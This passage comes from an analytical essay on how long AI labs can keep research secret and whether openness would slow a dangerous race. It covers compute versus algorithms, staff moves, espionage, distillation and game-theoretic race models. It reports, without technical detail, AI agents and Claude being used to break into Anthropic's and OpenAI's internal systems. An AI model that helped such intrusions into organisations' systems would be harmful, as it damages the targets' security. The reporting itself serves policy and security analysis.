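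I put less weight on the frontier result than on the rest, for three reasons. First, Llama 2 was not the best model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 26 times as much computation to train it. Computation grew about 190-fold from GPT-4, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2. Second, the figures for large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are outsiders' guesses. Mertens and colleagues still found that computation mattered most when they repeated the analysis without those guesses, but that version leaves out most of the models whose secrets are in question. Third, the estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own advantages have such wide margins of error that the true advantage could be very large or zero.

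### Kaplan's opposite conclusion

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes far more of the progress to methods. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world when they came out, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's computation have usually been too high.

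His co-founder Sam McCandlish was a little more cautious and credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, that "most" in the claim about computation leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Kaplan's data show how much a lab can improve a model after the first phase of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

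That last comparison explains much of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure how much computation these models use while answering. GPT-4.5 was therefore the best model in their data, though OpenAI had shown months earlier with o1 that there was another way to improve models. When they added ten reasoning models, computation mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, before most of the progress that Kaplan describes.

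The two also use different definitions. Kaplan's definition of algorithmic progress includes every improvement in method, whether or not other labs have it. Only the company term in the study corresponds to an advantage that secrecy could protect. If all the leading labs have found much the same methods, those methods could account for most of the field's progress but little of one lab's lead.

The gains from better methods are also hard to separate from the gains from more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A lab needs both the design and the chips for a large run to get the fourfold gain, so an analyst could credit it to either. Labs also need chips to find new methods, and Kaplan still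 calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

The claim that computation accounted for nearly all of the progress at the frontier is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's lead in 2026, given the size of the training runs Kaplan reports. Epoch's speculative estimates also suggest that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about eight times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Kaplan is probably closer to the truth about 2026, although outsiders can't check his figures. If he is right, rivals that already have enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations would gain a great deal from learning Anthropic's methods.

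Anthropic appears to agree. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may be overestimating what its rivals would gain, whereas OpenAI seems to have underestimated this before releasing o1.

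## Can a lab keep its research secret?

Rivals caught up with o1 partly by studying a product OpenAI chose to release. They can also learn about findings that a lab has tried to keep secret, because researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and hackers read their messages.

### Why an insight is harder to guard than a model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, so the lab's security staff would have a chance to notice the theft. An insight can be much smaller. Chinchilla's main lesson fits in one sentence, and the method behind R1 fits in a short paragraph. Anyone who understands such a finding can take it with them without sending anything over the company's network.

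Some of what a lab knows is harder to transfer. Researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, mostly by working alongside people who already have it. A spy can't copy that sense from a file, but a rival can hire a researcher who has it. Engineering details fall in between, since there are too many to remember but they fit easily into documents and code.

### Who needs to know?

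Yudkowsky doubted that a company could keep an idea secret if 150 employees knew it. If, for example, each of *n* people has a 1% chance per year of leaking the secret, the chance that it survives *t* years is 0.99^(*nt*).

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts a year | Time until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6.9 years |
| 150 | 22% | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 25 days |

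The 1% figure is invented, and real people don't leak independently of one another. But at any constant leak rate per person, halving the number of people who know doubles the time the secret is likely to last.

Yudkowsky's alternative was a need-to-know rule. He wanted DeepMind to let small, separate groups keep their results from both the public and the rest of the company, perhaps reporting only to Hassabis. He didn't know of anywhere that could run a sizeable closed project staffed by people he would trust, but one anonymous participant in the chat thought it should be possible to find five such people.

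Such a rule also slows the research, because colleagues outside the partition can't spot a mistake or supply a missing idea. GCHQ's secrecy delayed its own work on public-key encryption in this way. AI companies mostly don't partition their research. OpenAI keeps the core source code for all its AI systems in one private repository, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). This makes the code easier to reach, both for engineers who want to reuse a colleague's work and for intruders.

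OpenAI has compartmentalized some projects. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. This fits Greenblatt's account, in which OpenAI kept the secret well until the release.

### Staff who move to rivals

In June 2026, two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within 48 hours of each other that they were leaving for its main competitors. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, went to OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google had brought Shazeer back only two years earlier, in a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. David Silver, a leading reinforcement learning expert at the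 lab, had already left to start his own company. Some people move more than once. Barret Zoph, a vice president for post-training research at OpenAI, left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, returned early in 2026 and had left again by June.

These people can all be useful without taking any files. A senior researcher presumably remembers which expensive experiments failed, and can't be expected to forget that when a new colleague proposes one of them.

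The law does little to stop researchers from taking a lab's secrets to their next employer. Most of the leading American labs are in California, where courts won't enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers to disclose an old employer's confidential methods, but it is much easier to prove that someone copied documents than that they suggested an experiment because they had seen it work elsewhere. British law is more favourable to employers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in London had non-competes of up to a year, with pay. By the end of a year, much of what a researcher knew would be out of date.

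Researchers move mostly to the labs with the most money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers who change jobs therefore probably spread findings among the leading American labs faster than they carry them to China. A leading lab that wants time for safety work has to worry about its American rivals first.

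### Conversation

Gossip leaves no record, so the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets and talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He also warned that labs kept sensitive material on outside software services that were easy to hack.

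Even a careful researcher can give away a lot without revealing a method. Many outsiders suspected that tree search was behind o1. If an OpenAI employee had told a friend at another lab not to bother with it, that might have saved the friend's team months.

### Theft and the courts

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while he was secretly involved with two Chinese companies. Prosecution may deter later thefts, but it can't restore a lead that has already been lost. The verdict came more than three and a half years after Ding began copying files in May 2022, which is longer than the time remaining in most of the forecasts from late 2026.

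Companies find it even harder to prove a case against a rival that only hired someone. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get trade secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not allege enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

### Break-ins

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details from employees' discussions of their latest work. According to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI's Internal AI Discussions?*, which summarises a New York Times report, the hacker did not reach the core code. The discussions may have been more useful than the code to someone who wanted insights rather than a finished product.

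Much the same happened to Anthropic three years later, when Cathedral, a security start-up, tested its defences under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral's AI agents got into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says that the agents never reached source code or weights, and that Cathedral has exaggerated what its findings mean for national security. It also told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and going through a supplier's, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

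If Anthropic is right, its strongest defences, which protected the code and the weights, worked. But staff discussed research on Slack, which intruders could reach without getting past those defences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest of that autumn's hacks and notes that OpenAI also works mainly on Slack.

Source code is not always safe either. In July 2026, three researchers from a small security firm, Hacktron AI, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's private code repository. They submitted a harmless proposed change to prove they had access, then stopped without reading anything. The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI paid them $6,500. Two months earlier, malicious software on two employees' devices had given attackers access to a limited part of OpenAI's code, according to the personal blog technonovaplus in *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack*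 (2026). That spring, Anthropic accidentally published the full source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Digital Applied counted 512,000 lines, which developers copied across the internet within hours.

Not every intruder uses a computer. Tangermann mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives.

Publicly known break-ins are a biased sample. Security researchers want credit for what they find, while a foreign intelligence service that had been reading a lab's messages for a year would keep quiet.

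### Copying a model through its answers

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Rivals can gain abilities this way without learning how the stronger model's owner trained it.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

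To see how much a model gains from distillation, Epoch AI looked at an experiment in which DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
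| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, tiny | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The tiny model kept most of R1's skill at routine mathematics but did little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. Judging by the mathematics scores alone, distillation seems to reduce the computation needed in the first phase of training by more than 99%. On the science questions the reduction is several-fold, and Epoch AI weakly guesses that this is also about right across a broad range of abilities. It doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a leading lab's computing power. Developers also still need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings.

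A lab can defend itself by hiding the model's chains of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, or by offering its best models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. A small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day it was announced and used it regularly, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access partly to information from an earlier breach at a contractor. The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, but a competitor with the same access could have collected training data.

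### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs had far stricter secrecy rules than any AI company. Army censors read the mail from Los Alamos, where the weapons were designed, and most workers at the uranium factories did not know what they were making. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was a German refugee and a communist. Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services, said the Soviet Union should not face blackmail by a country that had the bomb.

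Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, a secret known to 150 randomly chosen employees has a 14% chance of reaching a spy, and one known to all of OpenAI's 4,500 or so employees has a 99% chance. The project's actual spies were more senior than a random sample, which made things worse.

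The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project's security staff achieved most of what they cared about. They kept the project secret from Germany and from Congress, which might have cut its funding. They paid less attention to the Soviet Union, which was an ally. The FBI and army intelligence shared the work of catching spies but disliked each other. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and many of them sympathised with communism.

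Turning such people away can backfire. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles.

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a copy of the bomb that the Americans had tested in July 1945. The historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies that the spies cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. His estimate is an expert's guess, and another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. Checking a design should still be quicker than inventing one, so Holloway is probably nearer the truth. Even Gordin agrees that the material spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty. Since Fuchs and Hall had sent the same design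 separately, the Soviets could be fairly sure that it was not a trap.

Espionage could erase more of a lead in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 but still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a rival lab that already has enough chips could try a stolen training method within weeks. The victim may also discover the theft too late, as American and British codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs, who had passed bomb secrets to the Soviets, only in 1949.

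### RAND's security levels

The best-known standard for protecting AI models comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
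| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from national-security agencies to do so. They set these budgets before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. Hacktron's three-person team would fall between SL2 and SL3 by size, but with Claude's help it got into the repository that holds all of OpenAI's core code.

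RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of a model's weights and giving fewer people direct access to them. These measures don't work well for research insights, because an employee can work with a model without having a copy of it but has to know what a training method is to work with it.

The labs' public commitments are also mostly about weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, but did not claim that the new measures would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable governments. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised the same year, also uses RAND's levels to describe how it protects weights. The labs have published much less about how they guard research findings. Journalists revealed OpenAI's limits on who could discuss o1. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment kept research details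 from the public but did not restrict people who already knew them.

### How many months?

No one has measured how long AI labs' secrets last, and outsiders don't know about the best-kept ones. The estimates below are judgements based on the known cases.

| Kind of finding | Plausible period of secrecy | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Already behind a product on sale | 4 to 9 months after release | Rivals study the product |
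| Unreleased, known to hundreds of staff | 6 to 18 months | Job moves and conversation |
| Unreleased, known to about a dozen | 1 to 3 years | Someone else finds it |
| A priority for a capable government | Perhaps only weeks | Espionage |

The first row is based on o1, which DeepSeek matched in four months, and AlphaFold 2, which academics nearly reproduced in seven. The second is based mainly on the ten months between the first reports of OpenAI's reasoning project and the release of o1. The third is the least certain, because it depends on how many others are looking for the same thing. A lab can't do much about that, but it can decide how many of its own staff know about its research and when to release a product.

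A lab can also lose its lead without a leak. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that, in a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. He puts cheaper computation first among the causes.

A lab's lead can be shorter than the time it keeps a finding secret, because a rival that knows a method works can often use it faster than the lab that found it. Suppose a finding stays secret for 12 months, and the leader needs eight months to build a system with it, while the rival needs five once the secret is out. The rival then finishes nine months after the leader. That would be enough for the six months of safety work that Bostrom imagined, but not for the year that Yudkowsky expected.

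## Could full openness slow the race instead?

Labs keep secrets to stay ahead, and the chance of getting ahead also makes them hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) argues that complete openness would remove that chance and most of the hurry. In his model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts. A shared rule limiting how much research each lab may do would extend this to 69 months. The labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately.

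Yudkowsky expected published findings to use up the time for safety work. If Gan is right, publishing everything could make the most dangerous period last nearly four times as long.

### How the model works

Gan takes his start and finish from the AI Futures Project. The period begins with an Automated Coder and ends with a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A racing lab gives 45% to customers, 5% to safety and 50% to capability research, which moves an index of capability, *F*, from 0 to 1:

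d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^0.5

Here *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, and *K* is the lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months. Research productivity, φ(*F*), rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast. Halving *x* from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22, partly because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

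Meanwhile, safety researchers build up knowledge, *S*, which lowers the monthly rate of catastrophe:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the speed of progress. A year of safety research cuts both terms to about 36% of what they would have been. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance.

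A lab that slows down has more safety knowledge at each stage but is exposed to that stage's dangers for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters more than the longer exposure. He calls the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the "value of a month". It is 8.3% at the racing pace and falls as labs slow down, so they keep slowing until it no longer outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

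Under a common rule, the only cost of waiting is impatience, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. For each of *N* racing labs, the cost is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The first term is larger than *r* because a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, but a lab deciding for itself considers only its own. With three labs, it counts a third of the harm, so it needs three times the safety benefit to justify waiting. The second term comes from the prize of commercial leadership. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. With π at 0.5, the racing lab's cost of waiting is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the cost under a common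 rule.

| Situation | Cost of waiting a month | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own research does | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

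Publication gets labs to the last row because they all work from the same findings and finish together. Their finishing date, *T*, now depends on *z*, the average of their research shares. Each lab's payoff becomes

e^(−*H*(*z*)) × e^(−*rT*(*z*)) × (*B* + Π/*N*)

*B* is the value of the lab's business and Π is the prize, which each lab has the same chance of winning whatever it does. When one of three labs does extra research, it raises the shared hazard and brings its own finish forward by only a third as much as if all three had done it. The lab therefore weighs harm against gain in the same ratio as a single owner of all three labs would.

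### Would labs really slow down?

How much they slow down depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation for 25%. In his model, the value of a month is proportional to the total hazard, so his results also imply figures for lower risks. In the table, the research shares for 75% and 25% and the figure of 69 months are Gan's own. The other entries are calculated from his formulas.

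| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Research share under full openness | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.06% | 69 months |
| 25% | 0.72% | About 48 months |
| 10% | About 4% | About 34 months |
| 5% | About 25% | About 22 months |

Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%. Labs would act on the risk their leaders believe in, whatever the true risk is. Under full openness, labs would no longer hurry to beat one another, but leaders who thought the risk was low would still see little reason to go slowly. If the true risk were 75% but every lab's leaders believed it was 5%, full openness would give them a period of about 22 months, only slightly longer than the 18 months of Gan's race.

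Labs also have reason to slow down only if safety researchers learn more in the meantime. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down, because waiting would only prolong the danger.

The model also leaves out the main worry about publication, that pooled findings speed everyone up. Because *z* is an average, three labs that share everything progress no faster than one lab working alone. This omission makes no difference if labs behave as Gan predicts, since each would cut its own research further to reach the same total. But if they all kept half their chips on research and never duplicated one another's work, Gan's formula implies that pooling would shorten the period from 18 months to about 12 and a half. Openness lengthens the time for safety work only if the labs respond to it by doing much less research.

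Another difficulty is that Gan gives every lab the same amount of computing power, growing at the same fixed rate, so nobody can buy a lead. In practice, a lab with twice as many chips could use a published method sooner and on a larger scale. Labs that published their methods would then still compete, but over data centres instead of ideas. If Mertens and colleagues are right that computing power accounts for most of the performance of the best models, much of the competition is already over data centres. The fixed growth rate is also hard to believe at the slow pace. In 69 months, six-month doublings would multiply a lab's computing power almost 3,000-fold, and investors would have to keep paying for this while models improved very slowly.

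### Why partial openness may give neither benefit

Gan acknowledges that publication in practice falls short of his ideal because findings come out late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

If labs hold papers back for six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, two labs that are less than six months apart gain little from each other's papers. The one behind has usually found the result itself by the time it comes out, so they go on competing as hard as before. The papers mostly help labs that are further behind, and may bring them into the race. In Gan's baseline, two racing labs take 28 months and run a 53% risk of catastrophe, three take 18 months with a 75% risk, and four take about 15 months with an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. When he lets each lab add danger of its own,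 more labs do not always race harder, but the total risk still rises with each added lab in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

Keeping some research private can be just as unhelpful. In the earlier five-ingredient example, a leader that published four ingredients and hid the fifth had a four-month lead. That is too short for the six months of safety work Bostrom imagined, but at Gan's value of κ it still improves the leader's odds against a rival by 35%, so the lead is worth racing for.

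Gan's calculations don't include foreign rivals. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs published only some of their work, the Chinese labs would have every American finding plus their own, and could still hope to win. Gan notes that publishing only to domestic labs would require limiting foreign access. Thousands of people at several companies would then have to keep the same secrets, and the labs have struggled to keep secrets even within one company.

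Full openness would also be hard to enforce. Once everyone else publishes, a lab gains by holding back one good finding, and outsiders can't easily tell that it has done so. Gan offers full openness as a benchmark and does not claim that it would enforce itself. The benchmark is useful because it shows that a policy's effect on the incentive to race can matter more than its effect on what rivals know. But AI companies today publish some findings, delay others and hide the most valuable, which is far from the conditions his result needs.

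### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

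The accord's details are still being worked out. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. They have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

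Gan expects none of this to slow the race, because the accord doesn't limit speed and a lab still gains as much as before by going faster. If the audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and he estimates that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, he estimates that it would be 4%.

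A voluntary promise to slow down would not help much either. If one of the three labs cut its research to the coordinated level, the others would go from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule binding all three.

Gan is probably right that the accord doesn't change the incentive to race, since the companies promised nothing about speed or publication. But in his model, an audit can matter only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. He doesn't consider what rivals might learn from an audit, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

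### What rivals know about each other

Economists and philosophers have reached opposite conclusions about whether such knowledge is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its precaution. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's precaution. All teams feel the same *enmity* towards each other, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

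When everyone's ability is public, the leading team takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. Its precautions equal its lead divided by its enmity, the level at which the second team no longer gains enough from winning to justify the risk of trying to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

The figures below use their formulas for a race between two teams. In the first row, enmity is 1 and abilities range from 0 to 2, so skill usually decides the race. In the second, enmity is 0.5 and abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so a team can win by taking risks.

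| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, skill matters a lot | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Weaker enmity, skill matters little | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs that constantly test their own models no longer have that option. They can still choose between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, and warned that secrecy can hinder trust. The reference entry *AI race* adds that the finding is itself hazardous, because teams that hear ignorance is safer may become more secretive.

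Teams in that model choose their precautions once and never respond to a rival's later choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can agree to stay level with safety knowledge, each knowing that if it races ahead, the other will race too.

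This threat works only if a firm notices the cheating. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and each firm can hide its newest models for six months. A firm that cheats then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race even when they can see everything if the danger is low enough, and hold back even when they can see very little if it's high enough. At levels of danger in between, they keep holding back only if they can see each other's progress after a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in revealing internal progress before release, for example through outside evaluators such as METR who work inside the company.

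The two models give different results mainly because the firms in the second already exercise some restraint, which they could abandon. A lab that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners if the two have no understanding, but if they do, the same knowledge reassures each that the other is keeping its word. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The leading labs may therefore be closer to such an understanding than their behaviour suggests, though the accord they signed that month contains no promise to slow down.

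Even then, better information doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, and neither firm is sure the other is reasonable enough to stop at all. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop, so neither goes first. Cooperation returns only when detection becomes faster still.

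### Races against imagined rivals

Countries that couldn't see each other's progress have sometimes raced against an opponent that wasn't trying to win. Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme because it expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The American project was just beginning to grow, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of the country's economic output.

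The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when German chemists had just discovered fission. By 1942 it was out of date, but German physicists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so their papers could no longer show how little progress they were making. American journals had also gone silent on fission, which helped convince the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov that his country had to catch up.

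The *missile gap* of the late 1950s was a clearer mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US Air Force and the CIA soon predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by about 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles ready, while the United States had about 40. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the belief that his country was behind, later wrote that this fear "was based on illusion".

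To correct this mistake, the Americans needed to know how many missiles the Soviets had, not how they worked. Finding out did not end the danger. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead, which humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba a year later.

These cases don't show that hidden rivals are usually weaker than they seem. Rivals have also been underestimated: American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. But AI has already had a small imagined race, when OpenAI's agents set out to match a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had never produced.

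### Methods and progress

Openness about methods means publishing what a rival needs to build the same thing. Openness about progress means revealing how capable a lab's private models are, how fast they are improving, and how much computing power the lab uses for research. Gan's slowdown through publication requires every lab to be open about its methods at the same time. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need only openness about progress, as did the Americans who overestimated Soviet missiles.

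The second kind would also make Gan's alternative more practical. He treats monitoring computing power as a separate policy from open publication because it makes no findings public. But if inspectors could measure how much computing power each lab used for research, they could enforce a common rule, which in his model produces the same 69 months. Labs would not have to give their methods to foreign rivals or trust one another to publish everything.

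Revealing progress can backfire by producing the demonstration effect. Rivals took reasoning models seriously once o1 showed how well they worked. But OpenAI might have kept o1 private for longer if it had known how far behind its rivals reportedly were. An outside evaluator could reduce the demonstration effect by reporting how capable a model is without describing how the lab trained it.

METR's October assessment came close to this, because it estimated Anthropic's pace without the details that might have helped competitors. But the estimate was very wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If Anthropic had promised its rivals to go no faster than before, the estimate would have made them suspicious, but they couldn't have used it to tell how far Anthropic had exceeded that pace.

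## What does closure cost safety research?

METR could estimate Anthropic's pace because Anthropic showed it internal evidence. Most outside safety researchers see far less. A lab that stops publishing may gain lead time, but fewer people can then use that time to find out whether its systems are safe.

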